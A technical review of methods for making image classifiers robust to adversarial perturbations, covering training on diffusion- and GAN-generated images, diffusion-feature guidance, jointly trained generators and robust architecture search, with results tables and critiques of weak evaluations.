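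A WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images was about 95% robust on fresh BigGAN images but 43.34% robust on real test photographs. With DDPM images, the figures were about 64% and 58.43%. BigGAN's images are apparently too easy and too similar to one another. Training on the original photographs alone gave 54.44% robustness on the real test photographs, so a million DDPM images produced a more robust classifier than the 50,000 photographs the generator learned from.

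### How much of the gain came from the images

The best-known result of the 2021 work is an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 66.10% for a WRN-70-16, a network with 267 million parameters. Adding a million DDPM images raised accuracy to 63.58%, and using 100 million images and training for 2,000 epochs raised it to 66.10%. This is slightly above the 65.87% that an earlier network had reached with external photographs.

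Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, provide the controls needed to interpret this. Their preprint later became two conference papers, one of them by Gowal and colleagues. The results for a million DDPM images are the same in both, so the two count as one piece of evidence. In the table, CutMix is an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, and the real photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

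| Training data | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| Plus 1 million DDPM images | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| Plus 1 million DDPM images, with CutMix | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| Plus 500,000 real photographs | 63.05% | 65.88% |
| Plus 500,000 real photographs, with CutMix | 62.06% | 66.56% |

Without CutMix, the generated images gave about three quarters of the gain that real photographs gave. The real photographs remained 2.3 points ahead with half as many images. The claim that generated data had overtaken external data therefore rests on an uneven comparison, in which the generated set was 100 times as large as the one in the table and the network trained for much longer.

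Longer training could also have inflated the first-stage gain of six points. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs without generated images and 800 with them, in batches twice as large, so the network processed twice as many images in the same number of weight updates. The extra training probably mattered little, because in a later test without generated data, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even at the best checkpoint. Nearly all of the gain can therefore be attributed to the generated images.

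CutMix works through weight averaging, a technique that all the runs in the table share. After each training step, the program updates a second copy of the weights, θ′, by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

and the researcher tests θ′ instead of θ. With τ = 0.995, half of the average comes from roughly the last 140 steps. Averaging helps most when the recent versions of the network are about equally good. Under robust overfitting they get steadily worse, and the average soon follows them down.

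Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix prevents this decline. CutMix added about three points when combined with averaging. Without averaging, its best checkpoint was no better than random cropping's, which agrees with the earlier view that augmentation does not help adversarial training. Of the three generators they tested, only DDPM produced images that stopped robust overfitting as CutMix did.

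The benefits of CutMix and generated images overlap because both partly address the same problem. On the WRN-70-16, CutMix alone added 2.90 points and generated images alone added 6.41, but the two together added 7.03, less than the 9.31 their separate gains sum to. On the smaller network, CutMix added nothing once generated images were used. In 2023, with better generated images, none of five augmentations beat random flips and crops.

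### Better diffusion models

By early 2023, every top-ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench that used no external data was trained with DDPM images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced these with images from EDM, a 2022 diffusion model that has a lower FID and needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. Their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2021 network's robust accuracy was 4.58 points lower, even though it had the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs and used twice as many generated images. The generator is probably the main cause of the difference, although Wang and colleagues also changed how the images were labelled.

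To test the effect of image quality directly, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each setting. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Ten steps gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. Better images led to higher robust accuracy, but most of the gain came by ten steps. Even the poor five-step images raised robust accuracy by about three points over training without generated images.

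They also compared two ways of labelling the images. The class-conditional version of EDM generates an image of a requested class, so the label is already known. Images from the unconditional version need pseudo-labels from a classifier. At twenty steps, the class-conditional images gave 63.35% and the unconditional ones 62.45%. The class-conditional images also had a slightly better FID, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the ten-step class-conditional images had a worse FID than the best unconditional ones and still gave a more robust network. That difference is only 0.36 points, however, and results varied by ±0.12 between runs.

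For the number of images, they held the WRN-28-10, 400 epochs and α = 0.3 fixed:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

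This is the cleanest measurement of what the images contribute. Adding a million of them gains 9.0 points between best checkpoints and 18.2 between last checkpoints, so early stopping alone would have produced about half of the larger gain. Robust overfitting practically disappears at 500,000 images.

Wang and colleagues attribute the leveling off at the end of the table to the network's limited capacity. Another reason is that the program draws only 14 million generated images for its batches in 400 epochs, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused.

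With 20 million images, longer training raised robust accuracy from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Going from one million to 50 million images at a fixed training length had added only 1.2 points. The second stage of the 2021 result, from 63.58% to 66.10%, therefore probably owed more to the 2,000 epochs than to the 100 million images. The two effects cannot really be separated, however, because long training helps only when there are enough images to prevent overfitting. Later scaling studies, which adopted the same recipe, vary images, network size and compute together.

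CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but splits them into 100 classes of 500 images each. In 2021, DDPM images produced a modest gain of 2.48 points on this dataset with a WRN-28-10. In 2023, a WRN-70-16 trained with EDM images classified 42.67% of test images correctly under attack, compared with a previous best of 34.64% without external data. The generator had improved more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with FID falling from 5.58 to 2.09.

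It is unclear why the images help. Wang and colleagues observed that training accuracy fell as they added images and concluded that some of the images must be hard to classify robustly. But training accuracy would also fall simply because the network trains on each image less often and cannot memorise it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may not be the most important factor.

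### What the images and the training cost

Wang and colleagues report times for A100 graphics processors. Sampling five million class-conditional CIFAR-10 images took 10.9 hours on four processors, or about 44 processor-hours, so 50 million would take about 440. Training the WRN-70-16 took 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight processors, so the 2,000 epochs behind the 70.69% result come to nearly two weeks, or about 2,650 processor-hours. Sampling accounts for roughly a seventh of the total processor time.

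A smaller run takes much less compute. Training the WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs takes about 92 processor-hours. Generating the million images for it takes another 44, because Wang and colleagues sampled five million and kept the 20% on which a classifier was most confident. None of these figures includes the trial runs used to choose settings or the training of the generator, which they downloaded already trained for CIFAR-10.

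Once trained, the classifier needs no more computation to run than any other network of its size. Defences that clean each incoming image with a diffusion model avoid adversarial training, but they need at least tens of times as much computation for every image they classify.

### Using the diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model learns something about the content of images by learning to remove noise from them, and training on its output uses this knowledge only indirectly. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) used it directly by training a small classifier on the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model, with no adversarial training. They added a fixed amount of noise to each image before passing it through the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, their most robust version under AutoAttack had 73% clean accuracy and 56% robust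 accuracy.

The 56% AutoAttack score is not reliable. The same classifier scored 44.38% under APGD, a self-adjusting form of PGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so the AutoAttack score should have been no higher than 44.38%. Another version scored 59.55% under APGD and 4% under AutoAttack. Random noise inside the classifier is a probable cause, since it makes gradients unreliable. Huang and colleagues report that robust accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages gradients over many noise draws. Yagoda and colleagues present the method as a low-compute option that performs below the best adversarially trained networks.

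Huang and colleagues also tested frozen features with the noise held constant. The features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but they needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual budget. Huang and colleagues therefore used the features to guide adversarial training.

1. It adds a little noise to the unperturbed image and records the frozen diffusion model's internal features, h_diff.
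2. It perturbs the image in the usual way and records the classifier's internal features for the perturbed version, h_cls.
3. A small trainable network g converts h_cls into the same format as h_diff.
4. The loss falls as the two sets of features become more alike.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{cls}}),\,h_{\text{diff}}\big)$$

where L_AT is the adversarial training loss and λ is 1.2. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.6. The classifier thus learns to give an attacked image the features that the diffusion model finds in the unattacked one. After training, the developer discards both the diffusion model and g, so the classifier is no slower and contains no randomness.

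The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
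|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 51.62% | 52.95% |
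| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The features raise robust accuracy in every row, and clean accuracy rises too, by 4.56 points in the first row. On CIFAR-10, the robust gain is 2.44 points without generated images and between 0.5 and 0.8 with them, so generated images seem to provide most of the same benefit on this dataset. The benefits overlap less on ImageNet, where the features alone added 2.37 points for ConvNeXt-B, the images alone added 4.94, and both together added 7.02.

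Huang and colleagues argue that generated images and diffusion features affect a classifier differently. They counted how many principal components of the classifier's features are needed to recover 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11, while diffusion features raised it to 42. With both, it was 15.

Two further tests on CIFAR-10 support using a diffusion model as the guide. When the features came from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images rather than denoise them, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than with no guide. Adversarially training the diffusion model's own encoder as the classifier, without generated images, gave 55.76% robust accuracy. This was about two points lower than using it as a guide, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long.

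### Larger images and other attacks

Most of this evidence comes from images of 32 × 32 pixels. Results on larger images are harder to interpret because the generator has often trained on more data than the classifier. TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy on it from 21.56% to 26.66% in 2021, but their generator had trained on all of ImageNet. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used EDM to reach 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet and 31.30% with one trained on ImageNet. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore comes from the external data used to train the generator.

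On ImageNet itself, the 2021 gains were slight. Five million DDPM images raised a ResNet-152 from 40.04% to 42.31% after 100 epochs of training and from 44.44% to 45.30% after 200. The smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.18 points. ImageNet has over twenty times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so extra images are less useful. The gain also shrank with longer training, which suggests that part of the benefit was only faster learning.

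The 2026 results are considerably better, with generated images alone adding 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 for ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and started both networks from DINOv3, a set of weights pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. Each network starts from the same weights with and without generated images, so the pretraining doesn't by itself explain the gain. However, it does introduce external data, and the networks' absolute scores are not comparable with those from 2021.

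*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2024) uses a diffusion model on ImageNet with much less computation than a full sampling run. It adds a random amount of noise to a training photograph and removes it in a single denoising step, which takes one pass through the diffusion model. With a lot of noise, the result may no longer show the original object. A dog can become a building, for example. Sastry and colleagues found that this does little harm, because such images are also visibly poor and the classifier learns to be less confident about them.

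They combined this with ordinary rather than adversarial training, so most of their results concern other kinds of robustness. On photographs with severe artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.87% to 20.87%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points. They also report better certified accuracy (accuracy with a mathematical guarantee) when a diffusion model cleans the input at test time. Neither result shows how the classifier alone would perform against PGD or AutoAttack.

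The type of attack limits these results as much as the image size does, because networks are usually trained and tested under the same norm. Generated images also help against ℓ2 attacks when the network is trained against them. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues used DDPM images to raise the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 72.56% to 77.37%, and in 2023 Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% with a WRN-70-16. But the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with the same number of images and epochs, scores only 69.78% under an ℓ2 attack of nearly the same size.

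Training with generated images can raise robust accuracy under one attack norm and lower it under another. In the ImageNet experiments of Huang and colleagues, these images raised ViT-B/16's robust accuracy by 3.26 points under ℓ∞ attack but lowered it from 53.26% to 50.75% under ℓ2 attack. ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy improved under both attacks.

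## Experiments with generators trained alongside the classifier

A generator that finishes training before the classifier starts cannot adapt to the classifier's weaknesses. From 2017, several groups trained the two networks together, usually as opponents in a two-player game. Some used the generator instead of PGD to produce perturbations. Others kept PGD and built a GAN in which the generator produces whole images and one network serves as both discriminator and classifier.

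The reported gains are mostly small. None of the groups discussed here tested with AutoAttack, so their robust accuracies are looser upper bounds than most of those in the previous section.

### Generators that replace PGD

The main attraction was that training would take less computation, because PGD's repeated steps account for most of the computation in adversarial training, while a generator produces a perturbation in one pass. *ZK-GanDef* (2019) cites earlier work in which training with iterative attacks on ImageNet took a cluster of GPU servers. A generator's perturbations might also be more varied, since multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity, according to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021).

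Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, gave their generator G the gradient Δ of the correct class's probability with respect to the image. G turns this gradient into a perturbation and learns to minimise

$$L_G = F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

where F(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The classifier minimises

$$L_F = \tfrac12 J(x,y) + \tfrac12 J(x+G(\Delta),\,y)$$

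where J is the cross-entropy loss. The two networks take turns, with one update each.

The constant c_g sets the penalty for large perturbations, and the method depends heavily on its value. Suppose a perturbation with a squared length of 0.25 cuts the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.2. With c_g = 1, the perturbation lowers the generator's loss from 0.9 to 0.45. With c_g = 4, it would raise the loss to 1.2, so leaving the image unchanged gives a lower loss. If c_g is very low, the generator produces enormous perturbations.

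Lee and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack was a single gradient step under the ℓ2 norm, computed either on the network itself or on another network. They reported robust accuracy only as plotted curves, in which their method outperformed training with the fast gradient sign method. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.48% to 80.33%, averaged over 50 runs, which is unusual for adversarial training. The generator may have acted mainly as a regulariser, but a one-step attack is too weak a test to settle this.

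The method was not especially fast either. Lee and colleagues report that it took three to four times as long as fast-gradient training, which needs about two passes per update. The total is therefore roughly the same as for PGD training with five to seven steps.

Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training*, studied a later version of the idea, based on a 2019 design by Wang and Yu. Their objective is

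$$\min_{D}\max_{G}\;\sum_i L\big(D(x_i),y_i\big)+L\big(D(x_i+\varepsilon\,G(I_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here D is the classifier, L is the cross-entropy loss and I is the generator's input. For ℓ∞ attacks, the generator's last operation is a tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, so no colour value can change by more than ε. For ℓ2 attacks, the program divides the output by its ℓ2 norm and multiplies it by ε. Two generators are trained at once to make the perturbations more varied.

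One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared four inputs to the generator: the image, the image with random noise, the sign of the classifier's gradient, and the image with that sign. It used a small VGG-style network (a plain stack of convolutional layers) and a perturbation budget of 16/255 in training. Without gradient information, robust accuracy was a little above 40% at a test budget of 4/255 and between 10% and 20% at 16/255. Both inputs with the gradient sign gave higher robust accuracy at every test budget but lowered clean accuracy further. The sign apparently gives the generator a useful starting direction, so it only has to learn how to improve on FGSM.

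Their preferred version used the gradient sign alone and a generator with twice as many channels, which helped slightly. Under PGD with 1,000 steps, it reached 57.33% accuracy at 4/255, 45.28% at 8/255 and 23.31% at 16/255. These figures are within half a point of the 100-step results, so a longer PGD run would probably not lower them much. However, Zhao and colleagues did not train the same network with ℓ∞ PGD, so their results do not show whether the generator did better or worse than the attack it replaced. They plotted the effect of each perturbation for only one image, where the generator's was stronger than FGSM's and weaker than PGD's.

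Zhao and colleagues compared generator training with PGD training under the ℓ2 norm, and the results show how misleading PGD can be as a test of robustness. At a budget of 128/255, the generator-trained network scored about 60% under PGD and the PGD-trained one about 40%. At 64/255, the generator-trained network scored 68.73% under PGD but only 22% against the researchers' own generator, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 22%. The apparent 20-point lead over PGD training at 128/255 may only reflect gradients that PGD could not follow.

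Zhao and colleagues count five backward passes per training step: two to compute gradients for the generators' input and three to update the networks. By this count, the method takes less compute than PGD training with more than four steps. They give no measured times, and the count treats all passes as equal. From the layer sizes they list, the wider of the two generators has more than six million weights, while the classifier has about 1.2 million. The generators could easily take more compute than the PGD steps they save when the classifier is this small, but they would add relatively little to the training of a WRN-70-16.

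### GANs that include the classifier

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) used a generator to supply more images and kept PGD as the attacker. They had noticed that in an adversarially trained network, the gradient of the loss stayed small around training images but kept growing around test images. They hoped images from a GAN would extend the protection to the space between the training images.

Their discriminator has two outputs, one for whether an image is real and one for its class. PGD perturbs the real images before the discriminator receives them. The two players' objectives use three terms:

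$$L_S=\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real}\mid X_{\text{real}})]+\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake}\mid X_{\text{fake}})]$$

$$L_{C_1}=\mathbb{E}[\log P(c\mid X_{\text{real}})],\qquad L_{C_2}=\mathbb{E}[\log P(c\mid X_{\text{fake}})]$$

The discriminator maximises L_S + L_C1, so it learns to recognise generated images and to classify real ones. The generator maximises L_C2 − L_S, so it learns to make images that pass as real and belong to the requested class c. In an earlier design, AC-GAN, the discriminator was also trained to classify generated images. Liu and Hsieh dropped this training objective because bad images gave the discriminator uninformative gradients.

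As a result, the network doesn't learn about classes directly from generated images until after the joint stage, when Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the discriminator as a classifier on real and generated images, both perturbed. The loss in this second stage is a weighted sum over the two sources, much like the one Gowal and colleagues later used with separately trained generators. Liu and Hsieh found that fine-tuning improved accuracy by a large margin, so joint training may not be necessary for much of the benefit.

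The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under PGD. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the budgets in the table are converted to the usual scale. The networks in both columns have the same design.

| Perturbation budget | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 81.45% | 81.1% |
| About 2.6/255 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| About 5.1/255 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
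| About 10.2/255 | 23.58% | 30.25% |

Liu and Hsieh also report a rise from 29.6% to 36.4% for a ResNet-18. On 143 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, robust accuracy at the largest budget, about 3.8/255, rose from 8.32% to 13.7%. Clean accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4%, which suggests the baseline was poorly trained.

Rob-GAN's results are the most encouraging for joint training, but PGD was the only attack used. The fine-tuning stage may also have given Rob-GAN more training than the baseline received.

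The attacks also helped the generator. If D is the discriminator's estimate that an image is real, the generator has to raise D from near 0 to near 1. Writing L_D and L_G for the fastest rates at which the discriminator's output changes with the image and the image changes with the generator's weights w, Liu and Hsieh derive

$$1 \;\lesssim\; L_D\,L_G\,\|w^{t+1}-w^{t}\|$$

When the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, L_D, is large, a tiny change in the generator's weights can be enough to fool the discriminator, and the generator learns little about real images. Adversarial training keeps L_D small near real images, so the generator has to make larger changes. Liu and Hsieh observed that GAN training converged three to seven times faster this way than with an ordinary GAN, but the developer still has to run PGD and train the generator.

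Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) proposed ATGAN in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*. Its generator takes an attacked image as input instead of random noise and tries to return a clean-looking version, which the discriminator then classifies. The generator stays in place after training, as in the input-cleaning defences that adaptive attacks have broken. To guard against such attacks, Wang, Jin and colleagues run PGD through the generator and the classifier together during training, so that the attacker maximises the cross-entropy of the combined system.

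The other two players minimise

$$L_D=\alpha(L_a+\beta L_b)-L_d$$

$$L_G=\alpha(L_a+\beta L_b)-L_g+\gamma L_f$$

L_a is the classification loss on clean images, and L_b is the loss on attacked images after the generator has processed them. L_d is high when the discriminator tells clean images from processed ones, and L_g is high when the discriminator mistakes processed images for clean ones. L_f measures how far the processed image is from the clean original in the features of a separate, pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, α is 5, β is 4 and γ is 10.

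The table compares ATGAN with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with seven steps.

| Training budget | Test budget | ATGAN | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8/255 | 67.8% | 60.4% |
| 2/255 | 14/255 | 64.6% | 54.4% |
| 6/255 | 8/255 | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 6/255 | 14/255 | 51.4% | 49.3% |

With a training budget of 8/255, ATGAN was worse than ResNet-18 at every test budget. It scored 58.8% at 8/255, and 56.0% against a 1,000-step attack. On SVHN, where the classifier was a 40-layer DenseNet, ATGAN did better, scoring 68.0% against 57.9% at the same training and test budgets. A 1,000-step attack lowered ATGAN's score to 64.2%.

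The high scores in the first two rows are hard to believe. A ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 scores 60.4% at 8/255, while a much larger WRN-28-10 trained at 8/255 reaches about 54% under AutoAttack. The seven-step attack probably misses many adversarial examples, and the 1,000-step check on CIFAR-10 covered only the version trained at 8/255, which had already scored below ResNet-18.

The MNIST results include a clear sign that an attack failed. One baseline network scores 85.7% at a budget of 0.15 and 99.9% at 0.3. Any perturbation allowed at 0.15 is also allowed at 0.3, so the network's true robust accuracy at 0.3 cannot exceed 85.7%. The cause may be the PGD step size, which is listed as 1 for MNIST, the full range of a pixel.

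### A discriminator for the classifier's features

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, used the two-player game without generating images or perturbations. Their discriminator reads the classifier's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) and guesses whether the input was clean or attacked. The classifier tries to label the image correctly while making this guess as hard as possible:

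$$\min_{C}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(z\mid x)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s\mid z)\big]$$

Here z is the list of logits, s records whether the input x was attacked, and q_C and q_D are the probabilities that the classifier and discriminator assign. With γ = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the logits contain no information about whether the input was attacked, so the classifier must rely on features that perturbations do not change. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

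Liu and colleagues report that GanDef is about as accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the best adversarial training methods of the time. The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 was PGD with 20 steps at 8/255. A variant that also uses the discriminator at test time had the highest overall accuracy when more than 41.7% of inputs were adversarial. GanDef trains on PGD examples, so it doesn't save computation. Its successor, *ZK-GanDef*, trains without adversarial examples to avoid the computation they require.

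### Instability and the move to images sampled in advance

PGD computes its attack from scratch against the current classifier at every training step, whereas a generator has to learn its attack while the classifier is changing. If the generator adapts too slowly, the classifier can lower its loss by countering the particular perturbations the generator produces, without becoming robust in general.

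Longer training did not fix this in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Between 100 and 300 epochs, the classifier's accuracy at 16/255 rose slightly under FGSM and fell under PGD. They suggest that the generator had overfitted to the one-step gradient direction, or that the two networks kept adjusting to each other without reaching an equilibrium. The classifier's accuracy on clean images exceeded 90% in training but was between 65% and 80% in testing. Weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, did not help and caused severe problems at higher settings.

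Balancing the classifier and generators takes a good deal of tuning. In *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, a workshop paper that preceded the longer study, Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023) set the classifier's learning rate at half the generators' so that the generators could keep up. Lee and colleagues instead set their generator's rate 1,000 times lower than the classifier's. The first version of GanDef fluctuated so much on MNIST that Liu and colleagues changed the classifier's loss to apply the penalty only to attacked images.

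Sampling the images in advance avoids these problems, which is probably one reason most later work used this approach. The developer can train the generator to completion, check its output, discard poor images and reuse the rest for any number of classifiers. The developer can also switch to a better generator without changing adversarial training, as happened when EDM replaced DDPM.

Image quality is probably another reason. Joint training suits GANs, which produce an image in one pass, but images from BigGAN and StyleGAN2 raised robust accuracy less than images from diffusion models did, even with separate training. Running a diffusion model inside every training step would take about 20 passes per new image, which would cancel the saving that made joint training attractive.

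## Experiments with architecture search for robustness

Architecture search changes the classifier's design rather than its training data. Since 2019, several groups have searched for designs that are more robust than hand-designed networks after the same adversarial training. Most report gains of a few percentage points on CIFAR-10. In the broadest comparison under AutoAttack, five of seven networks from searches for robustness beat the better of two hand-designed baselines, by 1.1 to 5.2 points. However, a network from a search for ordinary accuracy alone also beat that baseline, by 1.1 points.

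### The parts of a search

An architecture search combines a space of possible architectures, a strategy for picking candidates and a score for rating them. In most of these studies, the program designs one or more small building blocks, called cells, and stacks copies of them to make the full network. A cell consists of nodes joined by connections, and each connection applies an operation such as a convolution, pooling or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.

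The search strategy may be random sampling, gradient descent or evolution. To save computation, researchers usually score candidate architectures as parts of one large shared network, called a supernet.

*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, 2023) groups these methods by what they add to the supernet's training. One trains the supernet on adversarial examples. Others add a term to the loss that limits how fast the output can change with the input, raises a certified bound or flattens the loss around each image. After the search, the researchers build the chosen design at full size and train it from scratch, usually on adversarial examples.

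### Differentiable search

A method called DARTS made it possible to search by gradient descent, and three of the robust methods below build on it. The supernet applies every operation on each connection and adds up the results, with weights from a softmax:

$$\bar o^{(i,j)}(x)=\sum_{o\in O}\frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o'\in O}\exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\,o(x)$$

O is the set of operations, and α is a number that the search learns for each operation on the connection from node i to node j. The program splits the training images in two. It uses one half to update the supernet's ordinary weights w and the other half to update α. With a robustness penalty R of strength γ, the problem is

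$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)+\gamma\,R\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

At the end, the program keeps the operation with the largest α on each connection and deletes the rest.

In this example, one connection has three possible operations, and the rest of the network stays fixed. A separable convolution filters each channel on its own before combining them, and a dilated convolution spreads its filter over a wider area by skipping pixels. The losses and penalties below are invented, and γ is 0.05.

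| Operation | Loss | Penalty R | Loss + 0.05 × R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable convolution | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| Dilated convolution | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| Skip connection | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

If the loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the three losses, the gradient for each α is the operation's weight times the difference between its own loss and that average. All three α values start at 0, so each operation has a weight of one third. Without the penalty, one step with a learning rate of 1 changes the α values to 0.050, 0.033 and −0.083, in the order of the table, and the separable convolution leads from then on. With the penalty, the first step gives 0.022, 0.039 and −0.061, and the search ends by selecting the dilated convolution.

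The choice depends heavily on γ. The search still selects the separable convolution when γ is below 0.025, but above 0.35 it selects the skip connection, which hardly amplifies perturbations but also learns nothing. Another weakness is that a good score for the supernet may not carry over to the final network, because only the supernet is a mixture.

### RobNets: sampling from an adversarially trained supernet

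Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, searched for architectures on CIFAR-10 using random sampling instead of gradient descent. Their cell has 14 connections, each of which may carry a 3 × 3 separable convolution, a skip connection, both or neither. This allows 2²⁸ designs, or about 270 million.

1. For each batch, the program switches off a random selection of operations, which leaves one candidate.
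2. It perturbs the images with seven PGD steps against that candidate and updates the weights that the candidate shares with the supernet.
3. After this training, it draws new candidates at random and gives each one three more epochs of adversarial training.
4. It measures each candidate's accuracy under PGD on held-out images.

A sample of 1,000 candidates averaged 50.3%, and those with more operations switched on tended to score higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that dense connections make a network more robust. But in this search space a denser cell usually has more convolutions and therefore more parameters, so part of the effect may come from the network's size.

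"When NAS Meets Robustness" lets every cell have a different design in its best network, RobNet-free. The paper samples 300 candidates at random and measures how much an attack changes the relation between each cell's input and output features. It discards the candidates with large changes, which leaves 68, and keeps the one with the highest robust accuracy after three epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under PGD with 100 steps at 8/255. All the networks had the same adversarial training.

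| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 million | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 million | 85.69% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 million | 82.79% | 52.57% |

Two pairs of networks are close enough in size for a fair comparison. RobNet-large is 1.78 points more robust than DenseNet-121, a hand-designed network with dense connections, but its clean accuracy is 4.15 points lower. RobNet-large-v2 is 3.36 points more robust than WRN-28-10, and its clean accuracy is only 0.74 points lower. RobNet-free is 5.11 points more robust than DenseNet-121, with about the same clean accuracy.

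This last result did not hold up well when Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) tested both networks again in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*. RobNet-free led DenseNet-121 by 1.22 points under the same 100-step attack (51.14% to 49.92%) and by 1.10 points under AutoAttack. Both teams report training for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD and the same learning-rate schedule, so the discrepancy between their results must come from chance or some smaller difference in training.

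The designs found on CIFAR-10 also worked on other datasets without a new search. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, RobNet-large scored 37.14% with 12.8 million parameters, compared with 35.99% for a ResNet-152 with 58.2 million. RobNet-free beat ResNet-50 by 8.36 points on SVHN but by only 1.49 on CIFAR-100.

### DSRNA: certified bounds and the Jacobian

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, put a measure of robustness directly into the objective of a differentiable search. They tried two measures.

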